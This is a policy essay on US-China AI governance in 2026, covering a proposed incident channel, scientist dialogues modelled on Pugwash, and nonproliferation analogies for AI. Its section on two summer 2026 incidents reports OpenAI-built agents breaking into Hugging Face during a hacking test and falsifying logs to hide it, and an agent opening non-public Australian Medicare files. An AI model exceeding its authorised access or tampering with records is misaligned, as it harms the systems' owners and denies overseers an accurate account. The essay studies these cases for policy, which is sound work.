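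The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China confirmed afterwards that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that China had given no date and that the United States had made no similar announcement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, thought the timing was much better than in 2024 and urged Washington to involve the companies that build frontier models because they know the products best.

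The dialogue began as part of the trade negotiations. On the weekend before Xi's state visit in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

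In its account of the summit, published late on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It also claimed that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and AI must stay under human control.

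The disagreement over names probably matters little, but the two governments also differ about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A Chinese spokesman said that Beijing wanted AI to be governed mainly through the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Washington and Moscow did not need a common view of the UN to run a hotline, so this disagreement should not prevent an AI channel from working, though it does make the channel less likely to grow into anything larger.

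In November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding and let the two sides compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue. At the summit, Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks, and the two leaders reached their understanding about the role of humans in military decisions.

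It is unclear whether the exchange promised by November took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, eight days after Trump and Xi met, which suggests that they did not count the summit as the exchange. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published on 24 November by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still carried a note that the dialogue was due that month.

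UDN also reported that officials were preparing the November round through the trade talks. This gives the dialogue two powerful sponsors, Bessent and He, but it also means that disputes over tariffs and chips could disrupt it. The dialogue survived one such dispute in November, when China's ministries objected to the new American chip rules but Xi still received Trump.

The two armed forces have more developed contacts. Their crisis communications group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), they were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves. These contacts haven't always worked. In February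 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call.

### Terms the two governments have not settled

The governments have announced a channel, but Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the line or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

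Descriptions of the channel differ in scope. The American proposal before the summit covered threats to national security, while the White House later referred to "SI incidents". Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. Caixin described a channel for incidents related to AI, and UDN described one for major emergencies. If a Chinese criminal used an American model to shut down a port in California, that would be both an AI incident and a threat to national security, but each government could say that the other should report it.

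Specialists have proposed several thresholds. Triolo suggests that a government should give notice when an autonomous agent gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

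A threshold based on the cause of an event, such as whether an autonomous agent was responsible, is hard to apply because the victim of a break-in may not know for weeks whether it was a person or a machine. Chan's threshold is easier to apply because a hospital knows when it has had to close. But it would miss break-ins that do no visible harm, including ones that might look like preparation for an attack.

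In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. He also thinks the two governments need a common understanding of how to respond. The 1971 agreement dealt with part of this problem by committing the side whose weapon was involved to try to make it safe. An equivalent for AI might be a commitment to shut down the agent and preserve its records.

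Governments also depend on companies for information about AI incidents. Without a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, a government may learn about an accident from the news or from its rival. Triolo argues that Washington and Beijing would each need such a system before they could agree on when to notify each other. He adds that the channel would need its own technical staff.

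### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

Two recent accidents involving OpenAI show how much this would matter. Neither victim was Chinese, but it is easy to imagine that they were.

In the larger incident, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

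In the other, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach on 10 September.

The table supposes that the files and the website had belonged to Chinese organisations and that the channel was already open.

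| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An agent opened the health files | Nothing, unless OpenAI had noticed and reported it |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked the website | Nothing, because OpenAI had not traced the attack to its agents |
| 16 July | The website disclosed the attack | That the US government had not ordered it and would question American developers |
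| 20 July | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source | That it was probably an accident during a test, if OpenAI had passed this on |
| 10 September | The victim's government learned about the health files | That an agent had opened them twelve weeks earlier |

For the website, the dangerous period would have been the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery. Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to computers in the United States and asked Washington about it. An American official who denied any American involvement would have been sincere but, a few days later, proved wrong. Beijing would then have had good reason to doubt the next denial. It would have been safer to reply on 16 July that the government had not ordered the attack and was looking into it, though that honest answer would not have been very reassuring.

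In 1967, Johnson's own forces had launched the aircraft, and the navy could tell him why. A president dealing with a private company's agents, however, has to wait until the company understands what its system has done, and in this case the system had tampered with the evidence.

The channel would still have been useful before 20 July if Beijing had made contact first. Chinese officials could have sent technical details of the attack, American officials could have passed them to the main developers, and OpenAI might have recognised its agents sooner. Most accounts of the channel focus on a government reporting its own side's accidents. In a case like this one, where the American government knew nothing, a question from the victim would have been more useful than such a report.

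Beijing would also have had to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to call it an accident. In the Liberty case Soviet forces could watch what the American aircraft did next, but Chinese officials could not look inside OpenAI. They might have wanted the logs or an independent account. METR, which measures AI models' abilities, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, which would have been much too late for a crisis over Taiwan.

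The Medicare case raises a different problem, because the delay lasted twelve weeks. If OpenAI did not notice the breach for most of that time, a duty to report would not have helped much, and the company would have needed better monitoring. If it noticed early, a duty to report could have cut the delay to days. But a company that has quietly broken into a foreign government's files has little reason to report it, particularly if the victim seems unaware. Promising to report an accidental nuclear explosion was a smaller commitment for either superpower, because the explosion would have been almost impossible to hide.

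Triolo's proposed threshold would cover both incidents, but Chan's would probably leave out the Medicare breach, since nobody lost a service or, as far as OpenAI could tell, a private record. Leaving it out may be acceptable, because governments are used to spying and rarely go to war over it. The United States did not respond with force when it discovered in 2015 that hackers, whom officials believed to be Chinese, had stolen the personnel records of more than 20 million people. But the agent in the Medicare breach would have been far more alarming inside a missile-warning system, even if it had only read some files. A sensible threshold would therefore depend on both the system the agent entered and the damage it did.

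### Whether the channel can be built up

Supporters of the channel can reply that the nuclear hotline also began with very little. The governments that opened it in 1963 had not agreed on triggers and did not write any down until 1971. The risk reduction centres came 24 years after the first link. Some commentators want the AI dialogue to grow in the same way. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent meetings between government technical experts, without bargaining, and leaving red lines until the two sides have built some trust. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking.

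McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, and demanding detailed triggers might have resulted in no channel at all. This is a good answer to the complaint that the announcement was thin. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic first goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. A commentary by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy suggests starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists, including AI-enabled cyberattacks. Neither government wants such misuse, so officials could practise sharing information about it without admitting to anything.

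The reply works less well for information from companies. The hotline was useful on its first day because each leader controlled the forces that might frighten the other. But the White House will not learn what an AI agent did overnight in a company's data centre from years of friendly meetings between diplomats. Each government has to arrange access to that information at home, through law or agreements with its developers, and doesn't need the other's consent to do so. The delay is therefore partly a choice, and the slow growth of the nuclear system doesn't excuse it.

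Governments negotiated the Chernobyl convention within five months of the accident, which shows that they can move faster. But a disaster had pushed them to act, and they already had decades of experience with reactors. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and its victim was American, yet it helped produce an agreement in principle within about ten weeks.

The two governments could take some useful steps without a treaty or a disaster. They could exchange the names of officials on duty and send regular test messages, as the teletype operators did. They could also rehearse the Hugging Face case with the victim in China, and time how long the American side took to find someone at OpenAI who could answer a question from Beijing.

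## Scientists' dialogues on the Pugwash model

American and Chinese experts had privately rehearsed AI accidents for several years before their governments agreed on a channel for incidents. The Cold War model for such talks is Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from rival blocs have discussed nuclear dangers since 1957. The advisory group that Kissinger and Allison proposed in 2023 belongs to the same tradition.

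### From the manifesto to the first conference

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew later died. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a statement on the new weapons and sent it to Albert Einstein, who signed it a few days before his own death in April 1955. Russell presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London that July. Nearly all of its eleven signatories were or later became Nobel laureates. They included the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie because Russell wanted both blocs to take the manifesto seriously. The signatories asked governments to give up war as a way of settling disputes, and they asked scientists to meet and assess the danger.

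Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, paid for the meeting and hosted it in his home village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. Twenty-two scientists came, including three from the Soviet Union and one from China, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan. They attended as individuals, so no government had to answer for what they said. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American bomb project in 1944 after concluding that Germany was not building a bomb, ran the organisation for its first sixteen years.

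### What historians credit to Pugwash

The conferences helped scientists on both sides agree on technical questions that were holding up talks between their governments. During the test-ban talks, for example, American officials worried that the Soviet Union could pass off an underground explosion as an earthquake. At the Pugwash conference of September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", on each other's territory. By December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had told President Kennedy he would allow three of them on Soviet territory.

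The idea went from a private meeting to an official offer in about three months, but it did not change the treaty. Washington also wanted at least seven inspections a year and Moscow would accept no more than three, so the Limited Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests and did not need black boxes.

Pugwash may have had more effect on missile defence. At a conference in India in 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences would drive both sides to build more missiles. Many Soviet participants found it odd to object to a defensive weapon, and Kosygin still took that view when he met Johnson in 1967. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives much of the credit for the change to contacts between scientists.

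There are other explanations. The defences around Moscow were expensive and of doubtful use. In 1967 the United States announced its own system, which gave Soviet leaders reason to fear a competition they might lose. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, also put the argument to Kosygin in person. Soviet leaders would therefore have heard it even without Pugwash, but later and only from an adversary.

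The conferences are hard to separate from official policy because the same people took part in both. Jerome Wiesner went to the Moscow conference at the end of 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, attended too, and in 1967 he used two French acquaintances from Pugwash to carry messages to North Vietnam, without success. On the Soviet side, the Academy of Sciences chose the delegates. Evangelista points out that this had an advantage, because although few outsiders could reach the Soviet leadership, once someone with access was persuaded, hardly anyone else had the power to block a change of policy.

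### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the nearest AI equivalent in form to the Pugwash conferences. Since 2023 they have brought together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Like the early Pugwash scientists, the participants publish joint statements.

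IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. In Oxford the scientists called for global action on AI safety. In Beijing they proposed red lines that would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own or deceiving their makers. In Venice they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies and fund verification research. The latest meeting listed was in Shanghai in July 2025, where Hinton, Yao and others discussed systems that deceive people.

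These statements show that eminent scientists in both countries share a set of fears, which is useful to an official who suspects that AI safety is an American or Chinese trick. But they are much less specific than the proposal for black boxes, which let Khrushchev offer three detectors and Kennedy ask where they would go. A government that wanted to accept the red line on seeking power would first need a way to test whether an AI system was doing so, and researchers have not agreed on one.

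### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a narrower and more private dialogue on AI in national security since October 2019. The idea came up when Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister at a Tsinghua forum that July. Participants described the dialogue's methods at a public Brookings event in January 2025, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). A foundation set up by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest pays for the meetings, much as Eaton paid for the first Pugwash conference.

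The two teams published nothing for the first few years. They began by exchanging memos. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos on how AI systems fail were the most valuable. Both teams had people at home who argued that caution was pointless because the other side did not understand the dangers and would rush ahead. The memos gave participants evidence against that argument. Pugwash did something similar for seismology, and mutual restraint depends on such evidence.

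The teams also found that they meant different things by the same words, so they wrote parallel glossaries in which each side gives its own definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said they took encouragement from the five recognised nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of discussion.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed war games for the dialogue so that neither team could tell which country had caused the accident, and at some meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same side. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a similar exercise in its report on unofficial talks held in May 2024. In that scenario, one country's weapon kills the other's pilot because of a software error. The players realised that nobody would believe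 the explanation, and the experts then drafted standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents.

Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had met 11 times by January 2025, and *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 14 by June 2026. The two governments held no AI dialogue in those seventeen months.

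### The Sisson and Jiang papers

In September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, two members of the dialogue published proposals side by side. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that energy, finance and healthcare should also be protected. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. According to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, neither government has publicly endorsed the papers.

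Jiang wants a definition of human control because two governments can sign the same text and do different things. One might require an officer to approve each target, while the other requires only that an officer can switch the system off, and both could claim human control. He has not defined the phrase himself. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a policy brief published in May, he wrote that doing so would take more research on how armed forces actually use AI.

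The red lines are narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear command, which Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua calls unrealistic in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. They would still allow software to sort satellite images or warn of a launch. Sisson's rule covers who may order an attack, but she points out that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions. A government could therefore obey the rule and still have to explain an intrusion that nobody ordered.

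Jiang's hotline is meant for a situation in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, the other country mistakes the response for an attack, and retaliation follows before anyone understands what has happened. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military line would help. She argues that Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer". If she is right, a new hotline would do little about an exchange that lasts minutes. It could still help with the aftermath, particularly if the faulty system was American and Chinese officials only had to listen.

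Chinese members of the dialogue do not all agree about the military side. Sun would rather build on the existing principle of human control than rush into substantive military talks.

### Tracing proposals into official texts

Participants in these dialogues make large claims for them. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, told the Brookings event that human control over nuclear launch decisions was one area of agreement from the talks. He said the participants were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in November 2024.

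The order of events fits his account, but Washington did not need the dialogue to give it the idea. The Pentagon had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise. If the dialogue had an effect, it was probably in Beijing, where Chinese participants could explain that China would give up little by making the promise and that the Americans meant it. Official talks during 2024 could also have conveyed this.

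An anonymous American participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the agenda of the 2023 summit near San Francisco if unofficial dialogues had not made officials comfortable with the subject. The participant said the dialogues influence officials through their former colleagues, who "debrief over a beer" with them. This account is plausible but impossible to check. By the time of the summit, ChatGPT had been available for a year and China had just attended a British summit on AI safety, so the subject might well have come up anyway.

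According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, the Brookings–Tsinghua talks also helped prepare the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. But Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at Brookings, called that meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Even if the experts persuaded the governments to meet, they evidently did not get them to agree on an agenda.

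The table compares the main proposals with what the governments had done by late November 2026.

| Proposal | Official result | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 | Possible in Beijing; already American policy |
| A military hotline for AI incidents | An incident channel, agreed through the trade talks | Weak: a common idea, and a different channel |
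| A shared definition of human control | None; the Shenzhen understanding left its terms undefined | None |
| Red lines around nuclear command systems | None made public | None |

The incident channel is weak evidence of Jiang's influence, even though it came two weeks after his paper. That is a short time for a think-tank paper to become American policy, and hotlines are the most familiar Cold War idea. The black boxes are a better example of influence because the device was specific and the route from the conference to Khrushchev's letter was short. There is no comparable evidence of influence for any of the AI proposals.

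This kind of influence may be hard to see by design. R. David Edelman, a former official and an American member of the dialogue, says in the Brookings podcast that its value lies partly in giving governments "total deniability". Officials can use an idea without ever saying where they found it. Deniability is a fair reason not to expect proof of influence, but the same reason would apply to a dialogue that had achieved nothing. The memos and glossaries are a safer basis for judging the dialogue, since they would be useful even if no leader ever adopted a proposal.

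### The employees' letter and the atomic scientists

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Kimball quotes a warning that leading technologists gave that month, apparently in the same letter, that they "could be close to automating AI research". They feared this might produce systems that people could neither understand nor control.

The closest precedent is a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard that predates Pugwash. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project signed it, asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published his surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Like the AI employees, they were warning about something they were building themselves, and before any disaster. But the AI employees could publish their warning, while the Chicago scientists worked in secret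 and had to send theirs through their superiors. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to the petition until 1 August, and Truman probably did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

After the war the atomic scientists organised in public, and their first success was domestic. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead. They had some influence over Congress but very little over Stalin, and the Baruch Plan failed at about the same time.

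If the same holds now, the employees should have more effect on their companies and on American law than on relations with China. One possible sign of their influence is that Amodei titled his own essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* two months after the letter. The title echoes the letter, so he probably had it in mind. But he also gave reasons of his own, including the attack on Hugging Face, so the letter may have contributed little beyond the phrase.

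The Russell–Einstein Manifesto worked differently. It came from a few famous people on both sides of the Cold War, most of whom did not build weapons. An appeal issued in Rome in July 2026, which Kimball describes, resembles the manifesto more closely. In it, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts asked governments to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. A famous physicist can get a minister's attention but is less likely than an engineer at OpenAI to know what next year's models will do.

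### Secrets, shares and party lines

Secrecy was also an obstacle at Pugwash, where many American scientists held security clearances and could not discuss weapon designs. They could still have useful discussions because the most important questions, such as how to tell an earthquake from an underground nuclear test, belonged to open science. Governments also owned the secrets, so one that wanted an agreement could release what its negotiators needed.

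Companies own the most important AI secrets, which is new. A researcher who explains how her company checks its models for deception may help a competitor in the same city as well as one in China. Her employer could lose even if the United States gained, and an official in Washington cannot simply give her permission to speak. Edelman calls AI "a private sector invention" on which no state has a monopoly. He adds that "intergovernmental" usually means companies are not invited.

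Researchers' shares in their companies are also new, at least on this scale. Institutions had a financial stake during the Cold War too. Edward Teller, a founder of the Livermore weapons laboratory, testified against the test ban in 1963, and his laboratory depended on weapons work, but he did not own part of it. Suppose an AI researcher holds $4 million in shares and expects an agreed slowdown to cut their price by a quarter, a loss of $1 million. She may still give honest advice, but a Chinese counterpart has reason to question her motives if she says a slowdown is unnecessary. For the same reason, the employees' letter is more credible, since many of its signatories were probably arguing against their own financial interest.

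Academics avoid most of this, which may be why IDAIS relies on them so heavily. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. But people outside the companies know less each year about the newest systems.

Chinese participants have limited independence, a problem earlier dialogues had with Soviet delegates, who could speak more freely about earthquakes than about Soviet policy. Similarly, the Chinese speakers at the Brookings event disagreed openly about whether artificial general intelligence was near but were more careful on military policy. Lu Chuanying said that China was restraining itself from an arms race. Schneider said that the United States had published policies on military AI and that she was still waiting for the Chinese ones.

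Such talks have long drawn suspicion. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed Pugwash as useful to Soviet propaganda. The anonymous participant in Thailand assumed that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans. The participant did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would reach Beijing faster.

Evangelista's point about the Soviet Union suggests that a delegate close to the leadership may be more useful than an independent one. If Chinese experts persuade Xi, he can give orders to China's laboratories, but Americans who persuade their president still have to bring in the companies. The dialogue has at least one link to those companies through Meserole, who now directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers. But the developers still decide how much of what they know he can share.

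## Nonproliferation and the problem of dual use

Unlike hotlines and expert talks, which leave every country free to build what it likes, nonproliferation requires most countries to go without something that a few others already have. Nearly every government has accepted this arrangement for nuclear weapons, and several well-known proposals for governing AI are modeled on it.

### The bargain in the treaty

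The NPT has two classes of member. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could join and keep their weapons, as long as they did not help others get any. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

In exchange, the countries without weapons receive two promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members with the technology to helping others use it. Article VI commits all members, in practice mainly the five nuclear powers, to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament. The countries without weapons also accept safeguards, declaring their nuclear material to the IAEA and admitting its inspectors.

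In his 1953 speech now known as "Atoms for Peace", President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations that countries should be able to share in nuclear technology if they did not use it for weapons. The NPT later made this exchange binding and added the promise of disarmament.

The second promise, disarmament, has been harder to keep. Williams (2026) points out in *Disarmament by Replacement* that states have deliberately given up weapons they no longer needed but almost never weapons they still valued. She thinks governments cannot simply ignore the promise, because the whole nuclear order rests on it.

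An AI treaty with the same structure would have this weakness too. The United States and China value advanced AI for their economies as well as their militaries, so nobody would have much reason to believe a promise from them to give it up. Other countries would be more likely to accept a share of the technology in exchange for joining.

### Four versions for AI

In a May 2023 statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI asked for something like an IAEA for AI. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for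 AI Governance* (2025).

In one respect this agency would be stronger than the IAEA, whose inspectors look for missing material and whose reactor safety standards are mostly advisory. The proposal is weaker in another respect, because it leaves open what a country would get in return for letting inspectors in. The agency that Kissinger and Allison proposed a few months later has the same gap.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a bargain he calls a Secure Chips Agreement. A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, summarises it as allowing powerful chips only to states with good enough domestic regulation of AI. An international agency would certify each country's rules. A government that wanted to import chips for large data centres would first have to pass a law on frontier models and obtain a certificate.

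Members of the chips agreement Belfield proposes would give up less than members of the NPT do. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, but a member of the chips agreement could build frontier models as long as it regulated them. That would make countries more willing to join. It also means that the exporting countries would have to meet the standard themselves, or the others would see the agreement as a way to keep them behind.

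The United States might not pass. Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO who wants governments to control AI as they control nuclear technology, complains in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that AI remains "almost entirely unregulated". LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks. Belfield's scheme would give governments a reason to govern AI at home, but it could not begin until at least the main chip suppliers had done so.

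Ian Bremmer, who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, borrow less from the nuclear model. In "The AI Power Paradox", a Foreign Affairs essay from August 2023, they accept that AI is far easier to copy and steal than a nuclear weapon. They want a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, and an understanding between the United States and China to keep dangerous systems from spreading. That understanding might extend arms-control monitoring to chips and data centres.

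Bremmer and Suleyman also want the rules to have no gaps, since a single country or company outside them could release a dangerous model to everyone. The NPT has never met that standard. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the treaty has remained in force.

The Australia Group is the least demanding model. Australia brought fifteen countries together in 1985, after Iraq made chemical weapons partly from ingredients it bought abroad. The members, now more than forty, keep common lists of chemicals, germs and equipment that exporters need a licence to sell. They also tell each other when they refuse a sale, so that another member does not make the sale instead. They have no treaty or inspectors, and they do not compensate countries they refuse to supply.

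An AI suppliers' group could control exports of advanced chips, the machines that make them and perhaps the weights of certain models. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have coordinated roughly like this on chip-making machines since 2023. Such a group can start quickly because only the suppliers have to agree. But it would be a group of allies aimed mainly at China, and it would not stop Chinese companies from sharing their own models.

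### How much the treaty achieved

The nuclear nonproliferation record appears impressive. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and today nine do. Allison and Herzog (2025) credit a robust nonproliferation regime with containing the spread. This Allison is a Yale political scientist, not Kissinger's co-author.

The Foreign Affairs essay that Minval translated gives the treaty much less credit. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes because the United States offered them protection and access to its markets, and threatened to end military support if they continued. Libya gave in to long American and British pressure. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the expense. Argentina and Brazil turned towards regional cooperation after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished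 weapons as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to resist outside pressure, and the nonproliferation regime could do almost nothing to stop them.

These cases show that the treaty was rarely enough by itself but often worked together with pressure. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, in the middle of the American campaign, and from then on inspectors could check whether it was keeping its promise. In 1992 the IAEA found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. That gave other governments evidence to act on, although they failed to stop the programme.

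Some of the essay's explanations are also less certain than they sound. In a series collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The bombs that weren't*, Andreas Persbo writes that much about the Swedish programme remains unknown, especially why it ended so suddenly. American intelligence had thought until 1964 that Sweden was on its way to a weapon. The essay also wrongly credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the Iraqi programme. Iraq secretly expanded its work on the bomb after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and the programme ended only after Iraq lost a war ten years later and had to admit inspectors.

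The essay uses luck to explain the absence of nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons went up to escort a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Good luck then helps explain why no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but not why Brazil has none, so it casts more doubt on crisis management and deterrence as models for AI than on the NPT.

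If nonproliferation depended heavily on superpower pressure, an AI regime would need a source of pressure too. Washington could pressure Seoul because South Korea depended on American troops. It has some comparable influence over countries that want American chips, but very little over China. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that cooperation between the superpowers underpinned nuclear nonproliferation and that their rivalry is now eroding it. In the Cold War, each superpower had reasons to keep the bomb from its own allies. Beijing has shown no similar wish to restrain Chinese developers, who release some of the strongest open-weight models.

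Free AI models also weaken an NPT-style bargain. The NPT could offer reactors and fuel as a reward because few countries could make them alone. A government that can download a good model will not accept much regulation in exchange for access to one, though it might for the chips needed to run it at scale.

### Controlling uranium, chips and weights

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, so a significant quantity of it weighs about 28 kilograms. Uranium is so dense that this amount takes up only about a litre and a half.

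A small lump of uranium is easy to hide, but governments can still control the material, partly because enriching it is difficult and requires an industrial plant, and partly because it can be tracked by weight. If a plant received 1,000 kilograms of uranium and its operator can find only 970, the operator has to explain where the other 30 went.

Bookkeeping can't detect the theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place and an inventory would show nothing missing. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. A thief could carry it on a portable drive or send it abroad in under 15 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second.

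When a developer releases a model openly, nobody needs to steal it. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that anyone who downloads such a model can also remove its safeguards cheaply by training it a little more on dangerous data. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of such a capability. The nearest equivalent would be a government letting anyone take unlimited amounts of bomb-grade uranium.

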